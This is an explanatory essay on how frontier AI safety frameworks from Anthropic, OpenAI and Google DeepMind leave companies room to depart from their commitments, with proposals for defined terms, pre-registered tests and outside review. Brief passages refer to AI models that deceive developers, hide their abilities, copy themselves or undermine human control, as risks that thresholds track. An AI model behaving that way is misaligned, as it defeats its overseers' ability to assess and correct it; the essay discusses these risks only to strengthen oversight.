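# Proposals for tightening frontier AI safety commitments

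## What is a frontier safety framework, and where can its text fail to bind?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these documents themselves, and most did so before any law required it. A common criticism is that the wording leaves a company free to depart from what its framework says. Researchers and civil society groups have proposed changes to the wording to prevent that.

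### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model reaches capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through one such promise in detail.

The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and with the model's advice has a chance of success above, say, 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the file of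 numbers that lets anyone run the model and strip out its restrictions. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal of an if-then commitment is that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise. Those who expect dangerous models soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it expect to pay for little more than testing. But the commitment depends on someone noticing when its condition is met. Having volunteers try to build a real weapon would settle the question, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers therefore use substitutes, most often sets of chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task, and somebody has to decide what a given score means. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which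 a framework calls for stronger safeguards, and these tests, scores and judgments together are its operationalization.

### From one policy to a dozen

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023 and credited the group with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert testers trying to misuse it could show any meaningful catastrophic risk. The company's board had to approve changes to the policy,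 after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later. It lists what a good policy should contain: limits on capability, protections, evaluations, a planned response if capabilities outrun protections, and accountability. METR already saw that a company might rewrite its promises, and under accountability it asked how a developer would ensure that changes to the policy do not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, in a passage it revised the next month after readers complained.

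Governments took up the idea in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Signatories could change their approach later, but had to explain why in public.

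The Seoul text has some of the looseness that critics later found in the frameworks. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, once to qualify whether companies test models before and during training. The last line is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. A signatory that publishes nothing faces no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the commitments in the same press release but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

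Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight, six had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

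### How to keep a promise and do nothing

The clause below is an invented illustration. No company has published it, though several of its phrases have close relatives in real frameworks.

> If we judge that a model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, we will apply appropriate safeguards before deployment, except where circumstances justify a different approach. We may update this policy.

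A company could adopt this clause, train a model that can walk a biology student through the hardest steps of making a weapon, and release the model a week later as planned without violating the clause.

The company might start by interpreting "significantly" narrowly. If a determined student could perhaps have got the same result from textbooks with more time, the company can decide that the model's help is real but not significant. "Appropriate safeguards" gives it even more room, because it can count terms of service that forbid weapons work as an appropriate safeguard. Amazon's framework has almost the same words: when a model crosses one of its thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", in the passage that METR quotes. Anthropic's version 2.2 was more exact about who receives the help, people with "basic technical backgrounds" such as an undergraduate science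 degree, but it too depended on whether the model could "significantly help" them.

The words "if we judge" may matter more than either adjective. The company has not promised to run any tests, and if it runs none, it never makes the judgment that would trigger the duty. If it does test, it chooses the tests and can decide what counts as a worrying score after seeing the results.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has drawn a similar complaint. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a few risks, including biological and chemical weapons, and demands evaluation of none. Their bar for a demand is very high. One of their reasons is that the framework is materially just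 a PDF file, which is true of every framework. OpenAI does make some firm promises, such as not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Coggins and colleagues have a stronger case about who decides what is sufficient. They quote provisions that let the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, reject the recommendations of OpenAI's internal safety group or decide without it. A board committee oversees those decisions, but the framework gives the safety group no power to block them.

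Even if an employee of the imaginary company insists that the model is plainly over the line, the company can still use its exception. "Circumstances" could be a rival's launch or a large customer's deadline, and "a different approach" could be no safeguards at all. Exceptions are not a defect in themselves. METR proposed one in 2023 for a developer that believes other developers' progress poses unacceptable risks and has exhausted other ways of preventing them. Such a developer might continue, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. The invented clause has no such condition and requires no disclosure. The company can decide alone and in secret, so an outsider couldn't distinguish the release from that of a harmless model. Without a duty to disclose, a company could also hide an override,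 in which it goes ahead although its framework's condition for going ahead is not met.

Real frameworks leave companies a lot of this kind of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to refine their practice, so I would not expect high scores.

 

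The gap between companies is more telling, since a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 51%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks were fuller after another round of updates but still "have weak teeth".

The imaginary company can also delete the clause the evening before the release, because "We may update this policy" requires neither a waiting period nor an explanation. Companies in this field revise their policies frequently, often for good reasons. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the RSP from September 2023 to May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* shows a ninth. Anthropic dates its versions and explains the changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company keeps no such log, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible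 adaptation from a weakened promise.

Conversely, a company may never review the clause again, so an exception it made for one emergency stays in force permanently.

The proposals come down to six devices, each aimed at one of these gaps:

- Defined terms would replace "significantly" and "appropriate" with descriptions that two readers would apply in the same way.
- Pre-registration would replace "if we judge" with tests and scores that the company records before anyone knows the results.
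- External sign-off would mean that someone outside management has to approve an exception before it takes effect.
- Public justification would end the silence, because a company that overrode its own rule would have to disclose the decision and give its reasons.
- A notice period would put a fixed time between the publication of an amendment and the day it takes effect.
- A sunset review would set a date on which a rule or exception lapses unless the company actively renews it.

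### What it means for a text to bind

Here, a framework binds a company if an outsider can tell whether the company kept its promise, and if breaking or changing the promise has a downside for the company. The downside can be a fine, a delay, public embarrassment, or the need to persuade someone who can refuse.

A promise can meet the first condition and barely meet the second. Anthropic's first RSP called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. A deadline leaves far less room for dispute than a word like "appropriate". Still, the public learned of the delay from Anthropic itself, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed and poorer tests. That may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic faced little consequence for the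 breach beyond writing a paragraph to explain it.

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The audits might help outsiders see whether the companies keep their word, though it is much less clear what a company would lose by breaking it.

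A company with a vague framework may still act carefully. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Many frameworks at the time were as loose as the scores above suggest. But binding wording matters most when a company would rather not act, and the safeguards companies chose to add in 2025 are weak evidence of what they would do then.

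Bengio and colleagues add that most such risk management is still voluntary, but some laws now apply to frameworks, notably California's SB 53 and, through its Code of Practice, the EU's AI Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says New York and Illinois have followed California's example. A legal duty to follow its own framework gives a company a stronger reason not to break it, but does not by itself make the wording clearer. Even under such a duty, the imaginary company would not have broken its clause by releasing its model on schedule.

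## How should the terms of a commitment be defined?

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The dispute was over a few words. In the model's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". For models at that level, the framework also calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, which the Midas Project said OpenAI had left out.

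Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that the model lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, since OpenAI explained its reading in the same report that announced the model. Critics raised the same safeguard again in July, according to Fortune (2026).

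A usable definition would have left much less to argue about. It should state its scope, so that readers know whether high cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards or whether the model must also be autonomous. It should include a test that an outsider could apply, which OpenAI admits it does not yet have for long-range autonomy. No wording covers every case, so the definition should also name the person who decides the doubtful ones. If a framework names nobody, the company decides by default and can wait until release day to do so.

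### What counts as deployment?

Many frameworks require tests or safeguards "before deployment", so a company can delay them by deciding that a release is not yet a deployment. Google did something close to this in 2025.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", without a safety report. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental", meant to put the model out in a limited way and collect feedback. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, which usually describes such tests, when the model reached its production launch. But TIME reported that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days before Doshi's statement.

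Google released the first model card on 16 April, together with a "Preview" version that the campaign group PauseAI calls essentially the same model. The card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google promised a fuller technical report once a final version was available, and that a longer report appeared in late June; the model was open to the public the whole time.

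PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised an open letter about the release. Sixty-three parliamentarians from across the UK signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They asked the company to define deployment in a way that matches common understanding, and suggested the wording "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed." They also asked for a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models, and for Google to name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model and say when they test it.

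Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. If deployment began that day, the institute's tests came too late to inform it. If an experimental release does not count as deployment, the same tests could still count as pre-deployment tests. Google did not make that argument, but the word "deployment" would have allowed it.

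Defining deployment would not have resolved the whole complaint. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper to the letter, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deploying a model. It alleges an explicit violation of a different promise, to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing, because Google had not answered when reporters asked. Neither promise, as PauseAI quotes it, has a deadline for publication. A company could accept the signatories' definition of deployment, finish its tests the night before a release and publish the results months later. The requested timeline would therefore have done more than the definition to get the report out on time.

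Companies can use other words in the same way. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. Under a definition like that, a commitment can stop covering a model because its maker has built a better one, even if the model is more capable than any on the market a year earlier.

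### Google DeepMind's glossary

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, is the first to include a glossary. The glossary separates four kinds of deployment, and the rules differ for each. The thresholds in the table are the framework's capability thresholds, mainly Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to "severe" harm. Version 3.1 added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

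| Kind of deployment | Who gets the model | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| External | People or organisations outside Google, up to the general public | Google assesses the capabilities of a new frontier model. If the model has reached a threshold, the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. |
| Low-risk external | Particular outside groups, privately and on a small scale | Google may skip the capability assessment if the same function finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that has reached a threshold. |
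| Internal | Google employees | Nobody has to approve the remaining risk. |
| High-risk internal | Google employees, for uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research | If the model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the same function must find the remaining risk acceptable. |

These definitions are an improvement. Under them, the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been an external deployment, and not a low-risk one, since a release to hundreds of millions of people is neither small nor private. The high-risk internal category also covers dangerous models that the company uses only internally, which the parliamentarians' wording leaves out. However, the framework sets no deadline for publishing a safety report, so Google could repeat the three-week gap of 2025 without breaching it.

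Google also has some discretion over what counts as a new model. It treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A later version needs a fresh assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities *and* Google believes that these could materially undermine its earlier case for the model's safety. Without a rule like this, Google would have to repeat the full assessment for every small update. But outsiders can't check whether the second condition is met, because it depends on what Google believes.

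Google's glossary doesn't define "acceptable", although a model that has reached a threshold may be released once the remaining risk is acceptable. Google lists what it will consider, including how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, but doesn't say how much risk is too much. The glossary entry on residual risk refers the reader to the capability thresholds for the acceptable level, but those depend on whether harm would be "severe" or "significant", and neither word is defined. Google will also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own adds little risk, so the acceptable level can change without any amendment to the text.

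Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is immature, and it writes that safeguards should balance safety with innovation. No company can yet reliably quantify these risks, so some judgment is unavoidable. That makes it more important to know who is judging, but the framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", which it also leaves undefined. This could be a committee of senior scientists or the manager of the product about to launch. In the one-paragraph section on governance, Google says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities but doesn't describe any of them.

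A member of GovAI, a research organisation, made similar complaints in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer calls the update a meaningful improvement but wants to know who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also asks Google to explain the difference between significant and severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the two thresholds differ only in that word. The review singles out the threshold for a model's stealth as "notably vague". A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The reviewer offers no replacement wording for any of these. Critics often point to a vague term without drafting a better one, and the parliamentarians' nine words on deployment are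 a rare exception.

### "Significantly redacted" and "catastrophic risk"

Anthropic has written a test for one of its vaguer-sounding terms. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and may redact sensitive parts. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", at least one outside party must review the full text.

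A report counts as significantly redacted if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important in judging the overall risk. The omission must prevent someone with only the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. This is much better than leaving "significantly" undefined, because it is designed to let readers check the conclusions and it uses the judgment of someone outside the company. Courts use a similar standard when they ask what a reasonable person would have done.

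In a court, however, a judge or jury applies the standard. Under the RSP, a report is significantly redacted if it meets the description "in the judgment of" the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The natural reading is that any one of the four is enough, which helps, because the LTBT could then insist on a review that the chief executive did not want. But no real researcher fills the role of the imagined one at this stage. A researcher would have to see the redacted passages to know whether they matter, and outside reviewers receive them only once a review begins.

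Anthropic has partly dealt with this by disclosing that each redaction exists, aiming to give a brief reason for it, and letting at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and object. Outsiders could check compliance more easily if the policy treated a report as significantly redacted whenever it withheld a test result that one of its conclusions depends on. This rule would sometimes require a review because of a harmless omission, but readers could apply it by looking at which results are missing. It would not help with the other condition, that the model be "highly capable". A model meets that condition only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automated AI research, which the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

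Anthropic assigns doubtful cases in general to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer works for the company, but outsiders at least know whom to ask.

Anthropic deliberately set no test for what counts as a "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, it says the term refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and has its "plain meaning" rather than a statutory one. California's SB 53 sets a much lower and more exact threshold, which Nolan gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic handles the statutory meaning in separate compliance documents because it wants the RSP to focus on the gravest dangers.

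That is a defensible reason, and a policy about the collapse of global systems probably shouldn't use a limit of 50 deaths. But the plain meaning leaves a very wide gap. An attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed California's threshold, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it threatened global systems. The same company might then treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic in one document but not in another. Each Risk Report must state the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, which will help readers somewhat, but Anthropic sets those criteria and can change them from one report to the next.

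Anthropic defines other terms in the same policy quite exactly. In the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it says catastrophic harm means consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A "well-resourced team" has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The "small number" of world-leading specialists whom the model might replace means, for example, hundreds. The threshold for known weapons has no such notes on "catastrophic damages" or "significantly help". A drafter could tighten it just by adding similar footnotes.

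### Narrow terms and broad terms

A more exactly worded rule can miss the case it was written for. The parliamentarians' definition would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would not cover a model that a company sells privately to a thousand businesses, since that model is not publicly accessible. Defining deployment as any use of the model by anyone would cover those sales, but it would also cover the safety tests that are supposed to come before deployment. The company would then have to decide which uses to ignore, so it would regain its discretion.

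Lawyers have long experience of both mistakes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on rules for new technologies, gives the example of a 1967 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. An object must complete a circle to be in orbit, so the missile complied with the treaty but created the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

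Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition.

In both cases the party that stood to lose from the bad wording could not correct it alone. The United States needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, and carmakers needed the legislature. A company that writes its own framework can usually correct it without anyone's agreement. It has an obvious reason to fix a definition that is too broad, because that slows its releases, but much less reason to fix one that is too narrow. If the broad term is a word like "acceptable", the company can read it narrowly without amending the framework.

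The article argues for exact terms in a framework, even though they will sometimes get a case wrong. It borrows a comparison from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", although some people drive dangerously at 50. The case for exact terms is even stronger when the company bound by the framework also enforces it.

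Drafters can reduce the cases where a definition misses its purpose by stating that purpose next to it. The article recommends this for laws, where a court can use the purpose to interpret an unclear provision, but notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work. A voluntary framework has no court to interpret it, but a stated purpose would still make it harder for a company to defend a release that followed the wording of the definition but defeated its purpose.

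### Redrafting the clause

The invented clause from the previous section promised "appropriate safeguards" before "deployment" if a model could "significantly help" someone build a biological weapon. The version below, also invented, defines those three terms and leaves the rest of the clause unchanged.

> If we judge that a model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, we will apply the required safeguards before deployment, except where circumstances justify a different approach. We may update this policy. A model would **significantly help** if its advice raises by at least 10 percentage points the chance that a person with a science degree, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training, could make and release a weapon able to kill more than 50 people. The comparison is with the same person working without generative AI. **Required safeguards** are measures that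 stop users from getting this advice. Two teams from outside the company will each spend 200 hours trying to get it from the version we plan to release. If either team succeeds, the required safeguards are not in place. **Deployment** means giving anyone outside the company access to the model, whatever we call the release. Access for up to 100 safety testers under contract does not count. This definition is meant to ensure that no outsider can misuse the model before the safeguards work. Our head of safety decides doubtful cases in writing, and we publish the decision before deployment.

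The person in the first definition comes from Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment, and the figure of 50 deaths comes from California's law. The last sentence of that definition matters because if the comparison allowed the person to use other companies' models, each new release by a rival would shrink the help that this model adds, until no model helped significantly. Google DeepMind avoids this problem in its misuse thresholds by measuring against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its example of a baseline.

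"Required safeguards" describes a result rather than a list of measures. Anthropic used to list specific controls for future capability levels but dropped this approach as "overly rigid", since a list written today may be out of date by the time a model needs it. A test of the result stays relevant for longer, but passing it is only a minimum, because two teams with 200 hours each may miss a way around the safeguards that millions of users find within days.

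The definition of deployment leaves out employees, much as Google DeepMind does for misuse, because the danger in this clause comes mainly from people outside the company. A clause about automated AI research would have to include employees. The numbers throughout are arbitrary, and a company could reasonably choose others. But stating a number lets people argue about whether 100 testers is too many before the company adopts the rule, and ask afterwards how many it had.

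With these definitions, the imaginary company could no longer count its terms of service as a safeguard, because a contract term would not stop either team. It also could not release the model to the public as an experiment and promise to add the safeguards later. But the words "if we judge" would still allow it to skip testing altogether, or to estimate the rise of 10 percentage points from easier tests that it chose itself.

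## Can the tests for a threshold be fixed in advance?

A company that chooses its tests after getting to know a model can choose ones the model will fail. Medical research has long had the reverse problem, in which a drug company can choose the outcomes on which its drug appears to succeed. A trial can measure deaths, hospital stays, blood pressure and much else. If the company measures twenty unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, and counts a result as real when chance alone would produce it at most 5 percent of the time, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent benefit. It can then report that benefit as though it had been looking for it all along.

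Pre-registration makes this much harder to hide. In a clinical trial, researchers use a public registry to record which outcome will decide whether the treatment works, how many patients they will recruit and how they will analyse the results, all before the first patient enrols. They can still change the plan, but the registry keeps the original entry, so anyone can compare the two versions. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance.

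An AI developer could do the same with the operationalization of a capability threshold. Before testing a model, it would write down:

- the tests, for example 200 questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures
- the effort it will put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities with extra training, better prompts, tools and repeated attempts
- the passing score, perhaps 60 percent if that is what specialists average
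- a safety margin, such as an alarm at 45 percent, because testers may miss some of what the model can do and the model may improve later
- the deciding rule, which settles what happens if the tests disagree or the result is uncertain.

The developer would then date the record, lodge it where it could not quietly alter it, run the tests and apply the rule.

Elicitation has no close equivalent in medicine. A drug company hopes to find an effect, so it has good reason to look hard. An AI developer usually hopes to find nothing dangerous, and it can get that result by making less effort. A model that fails a chemistry problem on the first attempt may solve it on one of the next nine. A developer can also get the result it wants by choosing among tests. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of scoring below the alarm level on any one test, a developer that runs five independent tests and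 relies on the most reassuring has a 67 percent chance of clearing the model.

### Starting from the harm

A passing score of 60 percent only stands in for some amount of danger, and several researchers want companies to state that amount first. SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve frameworks, has called for quantitative thresholds. In the GovAI paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a threshold that combines probability with severity, under which the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They think such thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on the capability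 thresholds for decisions.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a company that places a model at Anthropic's level 4 if the model's yearly risk before safeguards exceeds one in 10,000. The threshold for level 3 would be one in a million. But the range that IAPS discusses runs down to one in 10 billion a year, a million times below the level 4 threshold in the example. That range is so wide that a company could choose almost any policy within it.

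It would also have trouble showing which side of the line a model was on. Under the invented clause about biological weapons, a model significantly helps if it raises a person's chance of success by 10 percentage points. If one person makes a serious attempt every ten years, a model at that limit adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, to the yearly probability of a successful attempt, which is a hundred times the 0.01 percent in the IAPS example. If one person tries every thousand years, the same model only just reaches 0.01 percent. Nobody knows the number of attempts well enough to choose between those assumptions, and a company that wanted a low answer could adjust its assumed number after seeing the test results. GovAI's advice therefore seems right for now. Calculating the risk helps a company see whether its passing score is far too lenient, but the decision should rest on something the company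 can measure.

### Anthropic's fixed tests

Anthropic's first RSP, in 2023, came fairly close to pre-registration. It included a test of autonomy, under which a model would reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic chose these tasks as early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy also fixed the effort allowed in testing, counting an ability even if the model showed it only after extra training that cost up to 1 percent as much as the original run.

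Anthropic measured the safety margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in efficiency. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which models became dangerous. If a model with one unit didn't trigger the alarm, models should become dangerous only beyond six units. The next test came at four units, which left time to react. The scheme depended on Anthropic guessing correctly how abilities grow with compute, but an outsider could at least compare what it did with what it had promised.

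Anthropic did not try to fix tests in advance for models far beyond those it had. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* that definitions of all the later levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it.

In October 2024 Anthropic also dropped the prespecified tests for the levels it had already defined. Under its new procedure, the company would first carry out "comprehensive testing", choosing the tests itself. Staff would then write a Capability Report making an "affirmative case" that the model was still far enough from the threshold. The report would go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

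Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls this a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The company took the idea from safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers in other industries use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that it wanted risk governance to be "iterative" because the field was changing so quickly.

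SaferAI called the change a step backwards and lowered its rating of Anthropic. It objected that the company had replaced measurable criteria with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company more because they had less to hold it to.

An affirmative case has an advantage over a fixed list of tests because it puts the burden of proof on the company. If a model fails all the listed tasks but does something alarming elsewhere, the company has to explain that too. But the people who write the case already know the results, and the company's own leaders approve it. Anthropic could have kept the fixed tests as a minimum and required the affirmative case as well. That would have answered most of SaferAI's objection while leaving Anthropic free to consider anything else it found.

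Anthropic has since moved further from fixed tests. It writes in the 2026 versions of the RSP that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a different kind of safety margin. It provides for "early warning evaluations" and an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level. A model should reach the alert threshold far enough ahead of the critical level that it doesn't cross that level unnoticed between full assessments. Google can base the alert on test results, expert opinion and "other sources of information". For AI research, it may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work.

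Google gives no values where it explains these alert thresholds, so a reader of the framework cannot tell what score on which test would trigger one. Google may also adjust the thresholds, or test more often, if AI progress is so fast that the buffer looks too small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response "may include updating the alert threshold".

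That second adjustment can be sensible. A test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought, and a test that flags every model soon becomes useless. But a company that had set an honest threshold and then regretted it would do the same thing. If Google registered the old value before testing and published its reasons for the new one, it could still make the adjustment, and outsiders could tell the two cases apart.

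### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a company can leave open even when it gives a number. The threshold matters because a model that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Crossing it can also trigger an external review. Anthropic revised the wording at least twice in under five months. The table draws on versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

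| Version | In force from | When research has sped up enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration. |
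| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to" even greater acceleration. |

Since version 3.1, a model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The first version compared progress with a past period, which outsiders could study. Version 3.1 instead used the rate at which a hypothetical Anthropic would progress without significant help from AI. Nobody can measure that rate, so the baseline is an estimate, and a higher estimate makes the threshold harder to reach. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added a baseline from its actual record, which is easier to check. But progress now has to be twice as fast as both baselines, so the addition can only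 make the threshold harder to reach. The same is true of the change from "could" to "likely".

"Double the rate" is also more demanding than it may appear, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two years at that pace give a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, gain, so progress has doubled if the company achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

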